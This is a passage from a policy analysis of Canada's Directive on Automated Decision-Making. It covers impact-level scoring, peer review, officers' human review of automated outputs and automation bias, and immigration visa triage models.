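Because the score is additive, a low result in one area can offset a high result in another. Under the current maximums, a system with every available point for impact and type of decision would have 60 points, or 35.5%. It would need at least 27 more from the project, its technology and its data to reach Level III. A simple set of rules that relied on little data could therefore make irreversible decisions about people's rights and still be rated Level II.

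The reverse is also possible in theory. A complicated system with sensitive data could require a human decision even if it scored no points for its effects on clients, because the maximum points for system, algorithm and data add up to exactly 87, the lowest score clearly in Level III. Few real systems will lie at either extreme, but the score can depart this far from the directive's descriptions of the levels, which are based on how serious, lasting and reversible the effects are.

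The Secretariat has changed its explanation of the impact levels to match how the score is calculated. In 2024, its page distinguished the levels by how reversible the effects were and how long they lasted. The October 2025 edition adds the context in which the system operates and the risk associated with its data. This describes the score more accurately, but "impact level" now refers to something broader than impact.

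Kaye objects to the confidence people place in a numerical score. She groups the Canadian tool with two others, one from the government of Dubai and one from Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, because all three turn an organization's self-assessment into a score. She warns that wrong or misread scores can create further risks, especially where guidance is poor. Her study is based partly on interviews in March 2024 with Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, who worked on the tool at the Secretariat. She did not rescore any systems to check departments' ratings, so her study does not measure how common these problems are.

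According to Kaye, Hall justifies the score by saying that it links the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. The Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging how significant it is compared with the others. Using personal data, for example, adds points because officials consider it an important source of risk. This is a reasonable way to set initial weights, but to show that they work, the Secretariat would need evidence that systems with higher scores do more harm when they go wrong. Kaye mentions no such test in describing how officials set the points.

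A fixed score does have advantages over a general instruction to use good judgment. Teams that give the same answers get the same result, and an official who wants a lower level has to change a specific answer that others can later read. The government could keep these advantages and address the cancelling-out problem by setting a minimum level for any system whose team selects "very high impact" on rights or "irreversible" effects, whatever its total score. Neither the published scoring rule nor the bands include such a minimum.

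### Self-scoring and its checks

A department that would prefer a low score can easily try different answers. According to the opening page of version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, people can use the tool as often as they need, and their answers stay on their own computers. The page also displays the impact level and scores. These features are sensible for a planning tool, but they also let a team just above a threshold find out which answers would bring it below, and nobody outside the department would see the earlier attempts.

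Deshaies acknowledged to Kaye that the quality of assessments varied, though he thought it had improved over five years. IT departments often completed the early ones, and he suggested that technical experts without a background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped to do this. The Secretariat now recommends a team with several kinds of expertise and offers help with the questions. Departments did not have to work with Deshaies's team, but he said those that did tended to produce more robust assessments.

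The assessment before launch is meant to confirm that the results match the system the department built. This should catch outdated answers, such as an audit trail that was planned but never built. It is less likely to correct an overly favourable view of the system's effects, because the same department answers the questions both times. The Secretariat can ask for documents that support the answers, but its page mentions no routine check of them.

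After launch, the department must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases or are at Level III or IV. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that departments also approve the assessment at each review, which would give the responsible official a reason to read the answers. On its October 2025 page, the Secretariat says departments must "review, approve and update" the assessment, so the government appears to have adopted this change.

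Departments must post the final results in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data and documents. Kaye interviewed William Tao, an immigration lawyer and critic of the AIA process, who was surprised to find that the immigration department had published an analysis by gender and age along with its assessment of a triage tool for youth work permits. From that document, lawyers learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorized applicants, which they could not have learned from the score alone.

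Readers can also check the arithmetic in Employment and Social Development Canada's assessment, where the points add up to the stated totals of 30 for risk and 29 for mitigation. The reasons behind the answers are harder to check. The department rated the model's effect on rights and freedoms as little to none. It explained this with a paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, and used the same paragraph to explain its rating on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. The 2025 questionnaire should make such an answer harder to defend, because it requires departments to explain how they arrived at the rating on rights and to name the human rights frameworks they considered.

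Peer review adds a check by people outside the project team, but only from Level II upwards. A department that wrongly scores a Level III system at Level II must still obtain a review, and the reviewers may notice the mistake. If it wrongly scores a system at Level I, the directive does not require a review.

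## What each impact level requires of humans

After the AIA is used to set a system's impact level, the responsible official looks up the duties in Appendix C of the directive, a table with a column for each level. One row covers human involvement in individual decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat titled it "Human-in-the-loop for decisions" in the 2023 text. In November 2024, the Government of Canada proposed renaming it "Ensuring human involvement" and adding duties at every level.

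| Levels | 2023 text | November 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | The system may decide without direct human involvement | The same permission, but people take part in quality assurance and can override the system's decisions |
| III and IV | The process has specific human intervention points, and a human makes the final decision | The process has clearly defined human involvement, and a human makes the final decision; people review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and can override its decisions and assessments |

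The 2023 wording for Levels I and II permits but does not require decisions without direct human involvement, so a department may still use officers. Employment and Social Development Canada reported partial automation for its Level I employment insurance model, although the results for that system include the standard statement that decisions "may be rendered without direct human involvement". The permission does not override an Act of Parliament, so if a programme's statute reserves a decision for an officer, an officer must make it at any impact level.

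Even at Level I, where decisions can be made without "direct" human involvement, people have some work to do, such as testing and monitoring the system. But nobody has to look at a particular client's file, so after a fully automated refusal, the first person to read the file may be whoever hears the client's appeal.

The 2023 text is also unclear about whether staff must be able to change a result at Levels I and II. It requires a system to allow for human intervention "when appropriate, as prescribed in Appendix C", and Appendix C prescribes none at those levels. The proposal would have settled this by giving staff the power to override results. The proposal's reference to quality assurance is vaguer. A team could probably satisfy it by checking a sample of decisions every month, without seeing any case before the client received the result.

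At Levels III and IV, the 2023 text specifies who makes the decision but not what that person must do beforehand. The proposal would also have required people to check the system's output for "accuracy" and "appropriateness", but it does not define either term. A sensible reading is that accuracy concerns whether the output is factually correct, and appropriateness whether it suits the particular client's case.

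### The rule since June 2025

Officials probably added or moved at least one requirement between the published proposal and the directive adopted on 24 June 2025. The first edition of the *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* cites the peer review duty as subsection 6.3.5, its number in the 2023 text (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025). The proposal would have made it 6.3.6, but the current edition of the guide cites it as 6.3.7. Officials had time to make such a change, since the Secretariat had set aside the winter of 2025 for governance and approvals.

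According to Button's guide, the threshold for human decisions is still Level III. The current peer review guide also lists "points of human intervention during the decision-making process" among the facts a department should document for its reviewer. These guides support the threshold and the continuing importance of intervention points, but they don't establish the exact wording of the requirements. Before it designs a process, a department must check the official text to see whether the override power and the review for accuracy became binding. A process in which officers review the output, can override it and make the final decision would satisfy both the 2023 text and the proposal at Levels III and IV.

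### What makes a decision final

The 2023 text defines "administrative decision" but not "final decision" or "human intervention point", and the proposal would not have defined them either. Readers have to infer what these two terms mean from the rest of the wording.

The final decision most naturally means the act that settles the matter for the client, such as granting a permit or imposing a penalty. A recommendation is not final, because an officer can still reject it. The last step in a process is not necessarily the final decision. If a system cancels a benefit and a clerk then mails the letter, the system has made the decision. The rule refers only to "a human", but an administrative decision is by definition the act of an authorized official, so the person must have the legal power to decide and be free to decide the other way.

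One file can contain more than one final decision. Opening an investigation can itself be an administrative decision, so if a Level III system selects businesses to investigate, an officer should decide whether to open each investigation, even if an officer will also decide the outcome. Sorting applications into queues is harder to classify. If a place in the queue does not itself affect the client's rights, privileges or interests, the system can probably assign it alone, provided an officer decides the application.

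The directive's requirement for intervention points is best read as an addition to the requirement that a person make the final decision. The text refers to "points" in the plural, places them "during the decision-making process" and joins them to the final decision with "and". On this stricter reading, a person must act at least once before the final decision, for instance by confirming the facts that a system has extracted from a medical report. A department could reply that the final decision is itself part of the process and that the plural covers a whole caseload, but that reading would make the first requirement almost redundant. The stricter reading still allows very light intervention, since the 2023 text does not specify how much the person must read or how long they must spend.

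### Automatic approvals with an officer's signature

Suppose a Level III system checks claims for a disability benefit. It finds some claimants medically eligible, and an officer then confirms their identity and approves payment.

If the officer can reopen the medical finding, the approval probably counts as a final human decision under the 2023 text, even if officers seldom reopen one. If the officer has to accept the finding, the department can still argue that an officer authorized the payment, but that argument is weak. The system settled medical eligibility, which was the main issue in the claim, and an officer who may decide only the remaining issues has not decided the claim.

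The rule on human decisions covers approvals as well as denials, so the department could not avoid the problem by arguing that approvals harm nobody. The directive requires an individual explanation only when a department denies a benefit or service or takes regulatory action. The drafters could have limited the rule on human decisions in the same way, but they did not. Including approvals also makes practical sense, because a client who receives a benefit by mistake may later have to repay it.

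The proposal would have made this process harder to defend. Someone would have had to review the medical finding for accuracy and appropriateness, and confirming the claimant's identity would not have met that requirement. However, the proposed duty to review covers "decisions or recommendations", while the proposed power to override covers "decisions and assessments". A department might argue that a bare risk score is an assessment but not a recommendation, so officers could override it but would not have to review it. The drafters could have prevented this by using the same words in both places.

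### Who is accountable

The 2023 text makes the assistant deputy minister responsible for human intervention, as for the directive's other duties, and gives no duties to the individual officers who sign decisions. An officer who approves files without reading them may break the law governing the programme or the department's instructions, but the assistant deputy minister is responsible if the system leaves officers no real opportunity to intervene.

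This division makes sense because officers do not choose the software or set their own caseloads. But an officer could still be blamed for a decision based on a score the officer cannot examine. The proposal would have helped by requiring a deputy head who delegated the responsibility to choose a "senior official", where the 2023 text allows "any other person". It would also have required departments, at Level II and above, to tell clients who were refused how officers used the system's output. A department would find it difficult to write that explanation if its officers had simply accepted the output.

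### Four levels but two rules

In both the 2023 text and the proposal, Levels I and II share one set of requirements for human involvement, and Levels III and IV share another. A system with a raw score of 84 may refuse clients on its own, while one with 87 may not, unless the 15% deduction lowers it by a level.

A single step has practical advantages. An intermediate category between a person making the final decision and the system making it might be hard to define. Officers' time is also limited, so it is reasonable to reserve it for decisions with serious effects. The other safeguards can still increase at each level. In House of Commons committee testimony published on openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, a former federal official who worked on the directive, suggested that Appendix C, which sets different compliance requirements for each type of impact, could inform a standard for assessing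 high-risk AI.

There is also a case for keeping Level III's rule on human involvement at Level IV. A person already has to make every Level III decision, so a second reviewer from outside the department and the Treasury Board's approval may add more protection than another sign-off from within it.

The design is weakest at Level II. The directive describes decisions at this level as having moderate effects on people's rights, health or economic interests, yet it lets a system refuse clients, as well as approve them, before anyone has read the file. A department could automate approvals and have an officer decide every proposed refusal, which would put officers where mistakes hurt clients most. The directive permits this but does not require it, even though the duty to explain individual refusals starts at Level II and departments therefore already have to identify them.

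The United Kingdom offers another possible middle step. *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes human involvement, which happens while a decision is being made, from human intervention, which comes after a significant and solely automated decision. A person subject to such a decision can ask for human review, and the reviewer must be able to change the decision. By these definitions, Canada's "human intervention points" are a form of involvement, and the 2024 proposal's new name for the row fits British usage better.

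People in the UK can request a review by a person, but the Canadian directive gives clients no equivalent right. The 2023 text places human intervention under "Quality assurance", not "Recourse". *Canada Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a commentary on the directive, similarly traces the graduated safeguards to concerns about quality assurance and transparency. The duty to involve humans is designed to improve decisions, which may also protect clients.

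The advocacy group AIGS Canada, in its submission *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), asked for stronger human oversight, continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It compared these safeguards with those in nuclear power and aviation. Such requirements would be excessive for a simple model that sorts routine claims. The case for them is stronger at Level IV, where the directive expects irreversible effects but requires no more human involvement than at Level III.

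### The other duties that rise with the level

The other safeguards increase more gradually with impact level. The table lists the duties in the 2023 text. Appendix C also requires general explanations at every level, which departments publish through the AIA and on their websites.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | None | In every service channel in use | Same, plus published documentation about the system | Same as III |
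| Explanation to the individual client | None | With each refusal or regulatory action | Same as II | Same as II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check on completion |
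| Continuity plans in case the system fails | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval before launch | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Five of the seven duties begin at Level II. A Level II system may therefore decide a client's case without a human decision-maker, but the client should receive notice and, after a refusal, reasons. Level III mainly adds that a human must make the decision and that the deputy head, a senior official, must approve the system before officers start to rely on it.

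An earlier plan would have required approval from outside the department at lower impact levels. The Government of Canada's draft guide, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, sends systems at Levels II and III to the Enterprise Architecture Review Board and also requires specific Treasury Board authority at Level IV. The 2023 text leaves Level III approval to the deputy head of the department that wants the system.

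The 2024 proposal would have extended the notice and training requirements to Level I. It would also have required recurring training that covered technical aspects of the system at Levels III and IV, whereas the 2023 text requires recurring courses only at Level IV. The difference matters for human intervention because a Level III officer has to decide whether to accept the system's output. The 2023 text requires that officer to complete courses, but it doesn't require the department to have a way to verify that they did.

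### How peer review works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide contains most of the procedure for peer review, much of it recommended practice. The Secretariat published the first edition on 6 January 2025, nearly five years after departments first had to comply with the directive.

The Secretariat names a 2020 report by University of Ottawa faculty members Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar, *Peer Review for Automated Decision-Making Tools Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as a key source. The university says the report also proposed improvements to the directive, and that the guide adopts many recommendations from CRAiEDL, an AI ethics research group involved in the work. The university is describing its own researchers' influence, but the Secretariat's acknowledgement gives its account some support.

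A department that needs a review first looks for reviewers in governments, universities, private firms or civil society organizations, including labour unions and advocacy groups. Alternatively, it can ask the Secretariat about using a designated advisory board. Under the guide, reviewers should have technical and ethical expertise and at least five years of relevant work experience, though a department may accept a mix of education and experience. Because one person may not have all the necessary skills, the guide strongly recommends several reviewers even where the directive requires only one.

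At Level IV, the 2023 text limits the choice of federal experts to the National Research Council, Statistics Canada and the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. At Level II and above, it also allows publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of the usual review. The proposal dropped this option, and the guide's list of reviewers does not include it.

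Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, such as earlier work on the system or a close relationship with the department. Payment can also create a conflict, but the guide allows it if the amount is fair and documented, preferably with the money going to the reviewer's institution. The guide also advises against two departments reviewing each other's systems. If the department cannot resolve a conflict, it should not hire the reviewer, or should end any existing agreement. These precautions reduce the department's influence but do not remove it, because the department still chooses and often pays the reviewer.

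The review should start late enough that the plans are unlikely to change, but early enough to leave time to fix the system. The guide suggests allowing one to three months, after any privacy assessment and once the AIA and the security assessment are at least under way. The department then gives the reviewer access to the model where possible, along with its records, which should cover the intervention points, staff instructions, data, bias tests and audit trails.

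The reviewer first checks the AIA's answers against the records to confirm the impact level. If the AIA needs an update, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. The update could change who has to make the decisions, for example by moving the system from Level II to Level III. It could also change the review itself, because a Level IV system needs a second expert.

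Next, the reviewer checks whether the department is ready to meet the directive's other requirements, and examines matters such as fairness, privacy, security and how the department built the model. Reviewers do not have to reproduce the system's outputs, so they may find that a department's method of testing for bias was sensible without independently confirming the results.

The final report should identify the version of the model, give an opinion on the impact level, separate major problems from minor ones and recommend specific changes. At Levels II and III, the reviewers write one joint report. Level IV requires at least two independent reports, which makes one reviewer's doubts less likely to be lost in drafting.

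The project lead prepares a response with corrective actions and commitments, and the assistant deputy minister considers the response and the report together before launch. According to the guide, major problems often require substantial changes before a system can launch. However, reviewers have no veto, and the department may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons.

Publishing peer reviews became compulsory in 2023, after the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had listed peer review among the challenges and risks to address. The 2023 text always allows departments to publish a summary instead of the full report. Under the guide, however, departments are expected to publish the full report in English and French on the Open Government Portal before launch, and may substitute a summary only if they justify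 it on grounds of security, privacy or intellectual property. The Secretariat encourages departments to publish their responses too but does not require it, so readers may not learn whether a department acted on a reviewer's criticism.

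## Making an officer's review effective

At Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. An officer can meet this requirement by agreeing with every recommendation, but the review protects clients only if officers overrule the system when it is wrong. The main obstacle is automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a benefits officer misses a forged payslip that the system did not flag. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice even though other evidence contradicts it, as when an officer refuses a claim that the system marked as suspicious, although a letter in the file explains the discrepancy.

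### Evidence on professionals and algorithmic advice

Experienced reviewers can also be misled by an automated system's wrong suggestions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. An AI system suggested how to classify each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. The paper does not give the size of the drop, so departments cannot use it to estimate an error rate for planning.

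Police officers have shown a similar trust in software. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research by Fussey and Murray on live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, regularly depart from the risk scores they receive, but often to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

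Officials do sometimes catch errors. In Allegheny County, in the United States, a tool estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years because of abuse or neglect. Child welfare staff use the estimate when deciding which reports to investigate. A 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The county gives supervisors full discretion over these decisions, which may have helped. But American judges have discretion too, so the freedom to disagree can't be the whole explanation.

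None of these studies involved Canadian federal officers, and the tasks differ in how easily a person can check the output. A benefits officer can compare a declared income with a payslip, but a judge cannot verify a forecast of reoffending on the day of the hearing. Human review should therefore work better for outputs about facts in the file than for predictions. However, the radiologists followed bad advice even though they had the image in front of them.

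### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a system makes alone, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He places the 2021 version of Canada's directive among the 14 and quotes its rule for high-impact decisions as an example of a policy that treats human oversight as essential to protecting values such as human rights.

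He starts from evidence that people judge algorithmic outputs badly, discounting accurate advice and relying on inaccurate advice. He thinks the task is partly to blame. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the original prediction. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In some studies, explanations of the output increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

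Green concludes from this that oversight rules fail to help and also do harm. They make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt, and they shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. He gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

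The criticism about false security applies to the mitigation points that an earlier version of the AIA gave for overrides, because departments earned them without any evidence that officers caught mistakes. The criticism about blame applies less well, since the directive holds the assistant deputy minister responsible, not the officer.

Green credits the directive as one of the policies that require agencies to assess an algorithm's accuracy and fairness in advance. But no policy in his survey requires agencies to test, before launch, how well people and the algorithm work together. The 2023 text and the 2024 proposal both have departments test the data and the model before launch, but neither one includes a test of the officers who will use the results, so the gap still remained.

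### Justifying the system first

Green proposes that agencies justify high-stakes systems before using them, instead of relying on human oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first ask whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning it is unacceptable however accurate the system becomes. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes.

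If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would rely mainly on the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add an algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions. The research would start with laypeople in a laboratory, move to practitioners, and continue as monitoring after launch.

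The directive instead ties human involvement to the impact level, and the need for discretion is only one of many questions used to set that level. A Level III system therefore needs an officer even if it is accurate and applies a fairly clear rule. At Level II, a system may refuse clients on its own, even if it is mediocre and makes judgment calls.

Green also proposes that the public, or a democratically accountable body, approve the agency's written justification. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. The directive's closest equivalent is the Treasury Board's approval at Level IV, but the directive doesn't provide for public debate.

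European authorities accept much of this diagnosis but still want human review. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* calls it an important safeguard but not a "silver bullet". The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) says in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that a person's participation must be active and have a real influence on the decision. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* warns that oversight may fail to protect people and could even leave them worse off, but notes that EU data protection law already requires substantive participation.

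Green considers it an open empirical question how effective human oversight can become. He cites studies in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. He does not want agencies simply to remove the human.

A more practical objection is that the cost of running experiments on every system before launch might lead departments to keep slower or less accurate manual processes. Green partly answers this by limiting his scheme to high-stakes uses, and Canada could limit a similar requirement to Levels III and IV. He is right to put the burden of proof on departments. A department that cites its officers as a safeguard should have some evidence that they catch errors, because the evidence from other countries is too mixed to assume they do.

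### Five conditions and the records that test them

**Authority.** An officer needs the legal power to reach a different result from the system's, and software that allows it. The EDPS checklist says the job description should state this power and the override control should be easy to reach. Officers should also be able to halt the whole system if they suspect a systematic fault. If the records show thousands of decisions without an override, or supervisors who reverse most overrides, officers may lack this authority in practice. In 2020 the United Kingdom's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardize grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

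An officer who sees only a score, without the client's file, has nothing to check it against. A department can probably detect when officers are not using the file from access logs, if they decide before opening the client's documents, and from case notes that repeat the system's wording. The EDPS also recommends showing officers a plain-language reason and a confidence score for each output. These may help, but given Green's evidence on explanations, a department should not treat them as a substitute for the file. A high confidence score might well discourage an officer from looking further.

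An officer who decides 100 files in a seven-hour day has just over four minutes for each. The EDPS suggests limiting the workload per shift and giving officers no other tasks during reviews. Time stamps can reveal a problem, especially if they show reviews getting shorter as the backlog grows or overrides becoming rarer late in the day. Some files are simple enough to review quickly without being careless, so a department should compare files of similar complexity.

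**Training.** A certificate of completion is weak evidence that an officer can spot a bad recommendation. The EDPS recommends exercises built on the system's known failures, instruction on automation bias, and periodic tests in which officers decide cases without the system. Those tests matter because people can lose skills they no longer practise. Training may be failing if officers miss known errors, or do worse without the system each year, even though their training records are complete. The department should also review its instructions to officers whenever it updates the system, since new software may fail in new ways.

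**Officers should not be penalized for disagreeing.** The EDPS notes that staff may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. An officer who accepts a wrong recommendation can point to the system, but one who rejects a right recommendation bears the blame alone. Some American agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for an override. This produces useful records, but if accepting a recommendation takes one click, it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. A department should worry if overrides fall after a disciplinary case or a new productivity target, or if managers audit only the officers who disagree.

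### The proposed duty to record overrides

The 2023 text requires departments to document a system's decisions and monitor its outcomes, but it does not mention overrides. In November 2024 the Government of Canada proposed that departments document client complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, then use the findings to identify and correct problems. This duty was not linked to the table of requirements by impact level, so it would have applied even at Level I.

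A companion change would have required departments to document the system's assessments as well as its decisions. This matters most at Levels III and IV, where the officer makes the final decision and the system may produce only an assessment. Unless the department has kept that assessment, nobody can count how often officers depart from it.

The drafters saw an override mainly as evidence about the system. In its 2024 slides, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed the duty under protections for persons with disabilities, as a way to document and correct system failures. An override can also be the officer's mistake, but the proposal did not require a reason for each override or define the term. Suppose a system recommends refusing a claim, the officer asks for another document, and the claimant's reply justifies approval. If one department logged this as an override and another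 logged it as a decision on new evidence, their figures would not be comparable.

Indirect evidence suggests that the government adopted the logging duty in June 2025. The Government of Canada describes the revision as improving testing and monitoring, and the 2025 questionnaire includes a question about whether departments log overrides. The peer review duty's new number is also consistent with the addition of the logging duty, the only new subsection that the proposal placed before it, but does not prove that the government adopted it.

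A department should check the official text, but it has good reason to keep the log anyway. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, gives the same June 2026 deadline for existing systems as Button does, so whatever duty the government adopted should now apply to older systems too.

### Why an override rate proves little

In an invented example, a system makes 10,000 recommendations to approve or refuse a claim. Each claim has one right answer, and 8% of the recommendations are wrong. Without officers, 800 decisions would be wrong. The table compares one office that overrides 1% of the recommendations with three versions of an office that overrides 7%.

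| Office | Overrides | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors officers missed | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, mostly right | 100 | 90 | 10 | 710 | 720 |
| 7%, mostly right | 700 | 600 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 7%, half right | 700 | 350 | 350 | 450 | 800 |
| 7%, at random | 700 | 56 | 644 | 744 | 1,388 |

The last three offices all override the system at the same rate, but one removes most of its errors, one doesn't reduce them, and one makes the results much worse. For a yes-or-no decision, overrides reduce errors only if officers are right in more than half of the cases where they disagree with the system. The 7% override rate doesn't show whether officers chose the right files, even though it is close to the system's error rate.

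An audit of overrides alone misses the errors in files where the officer agreed with the system, because those files never enter the override log. A manager who relied on such an audit would prefer the office with a 1% override rate, where 90% of overrides are right, to the office with a 7% rate, where about 86% are right. Yet the 1% office misses 710 errors, while the 7% office misses 200.

Complaints will reveal some wrong decisions. But clients can complain only about decisions they know or suspect are wrong, and someone the department wrongly approved has little reason to object. A log of overrides and complaints could therefore make a system look too strict when it wrongly approves people as well as wrongly refusing them.

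The department can fill this gap with a blind review, in which experienced officers decide a random sample of files again without seeing the system's recommendation or the first officer's decision. If the reviewers are accurate and check 500 files from each office, they would find about 36 wrong decisions at the 1% office, 15 at the better 7% office, and 69 at the office that overrides at random. The counts would vary by chance, but rarely by so much that one office could be mistaken for another. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing 500 files would take about 170 hours.

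The sample should also cover different outcomes, as the EDPS advises. A random sample of 500 recommendations from the office with the 1% override rate would include only about five overrides, so the department should sample accepted and overridden recommendations separately and weight the results by how common each is.

In real cases, reviewers make mistakes, and two careful officers may reasonably disagree about a discretionary decision. Having two officers review some of the files independently would show how often they disagree. If they disagree on 5% of files, a measured error rate of 6% may mean very little. Mistakes also differ in their consequences, so the department should count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately.

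The example is also an argument against a minimum override rate. Green describes European guidance under which decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. Frequent agreement is a sensible warning sign, but a required override rate would be a bad target. If only 1% of 10,000 recommendations were wrong, officers who had to override 7% would override at least 600 correct ones. A system that does need many overrides probably needs repair, and Green and the EDPS say that officers should not have to make up for a flawed system.

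### Proposals for stronger review

The safety cases that AIGS Canada requested in the fourth review could make its general call for stronger human oversight testable. The department would have to argue, using results, that officers catch enough of the system's errors, rather than just state that an officer reviews each recommendation. The group also asked for scenario planning, which could cover events such as a sudden rise in applications, when officers have the least time and the system may be working with unfamiliar cases.

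A department could get the results from a trial before launch, like the one Green proposes. It could take closed files whose correct outcome it has verified independently, attach wrong recommendations to some, and have officers decide the files with and without the system. The trial would show how many errors officers catch and how often they reject good advice, without affecting any real client. Of the proposals here, this one would add the most to the directive, because it would produce evidence while the department could still change the process or abandon the system.

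The EDPS recommends inserting occasional false outputs after launch to see whether officers notice, provided that this does not harm anyone. In a system that processes applications, the department would have to intercept these test cases before they produced a decision for a client. The method measures the share of known errors that officers catch, which an override log does not show. Its weakness is that officers may be more careful if they recognize the test cases.

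For decisions with legal or other serious effects, the EDPS also suggests that more than one person review the case independently, with a set procedure for resolving disagreements. The government could use this to give Level IV a stronger rule than Level III. If two officers each caught 75% of errors and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 94%. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because both would see the same recommendation. The second review would be more useful if the department hid the system's output from that officer until they had recorded a decision.

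## Three federal systems followed from score to decision

Officers took part in all three systems. IRCC, the immigration department, rated its visa triage models at Level II. Employment and Social Development Canada rated its employment insurance workload model at Level I, and the Public Health Agency of Canada rated one function of ArriveCAN, the pandemic border app, at Level II. The directive did not require an officer to make the final decision at either level, so what officers could see and change depended on each department's design choices.

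### How the visa models learned from past decisions

People from many countries need a temporary resident visa to visit Canada. An applicant must be eligible, which means meeting the programme's requirements, and admissible, which involves security and criminal checks. The models deal only with eligibility.

Senior managers at IRCC agreed in 2017 to use AI to generate "if-then" rules because visa applications were rising, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* describes a 2018 pilot on online applications from China. Applications from India followed the same year. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, the department updated both models in January 2022 and added a third for every other country. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canadas Temporary Resident Visa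 Applications*, already counted three triage systems in 2020, so older descriptions of "three systems" probably don't refer to the current three.

Meurrens on Immigration summarizes government records on the China model, which applied two sets of rules in turn. Staff at IRCC's Beijing office wrote the first set from statistics, industry trends and historical data. Software produced the second by searching earlier applications from China for patterns associated with approval or refusal.

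Analysts first chose facts about applicants that IRCC had recorded reliably. The software then built a decision tree, using a series of either-or questions to split the past applications into smaller and smaller groups, so that each application ended up in exactly one final group. If officers had decided nearly all the applications in a final group the same way, the questions leading to that group became a rule. The "confidence threshold" is how consistently a rule has to lead to the same outcome.

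Suppose officers had approved 1,980 of 2,000 past applicants (99%) who had visited Canada before, had held the same job for five years and planned to stay less than a month. If the threshold were 97%, that combination would become a rule, and the next applicant who fitted it would count as routine. A group with a past approval rate of 80% would not produce such a rule.

The software learned to predict officers' past decisions, so any unfairness in those decisions could carry over. Such unfairness would lower a group's approval rate in the historical data, so fewer rules would cover its members and fewer of them would receive an automatic finding. It would not cause automatic refusals, because IRCC uses the rules only to approve.

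People review the rules before IRCC uses them, and the system cannot add or change rules on its own. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* lists among the reviewers policy experts, migration officers, data analysts, and lawyers who look for problems under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The department keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, so applicants cannot tell in advance whether they count as routine, or check whether a rule is reasonable.

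### What officers still decide on a visa

An application goes through four steps:

1. The system identifies routine applications, such as those from some people whom IRCC has approved to visit Canada in the past 10 years.
2. It gives each routine application a favourable eligibility finding.
3. It sorts the other applications by complexity and passes them to officers, who assess eligibility themselves.
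4. An officer reviews every application for admissibility and makes the final decision.

The officer at the last step can overturn an automatic eligibility finding. Only an officer can refuse an application, and IRCC (2022) wrote when announcing the third model that the system "never refuses or recommends refusing applications".

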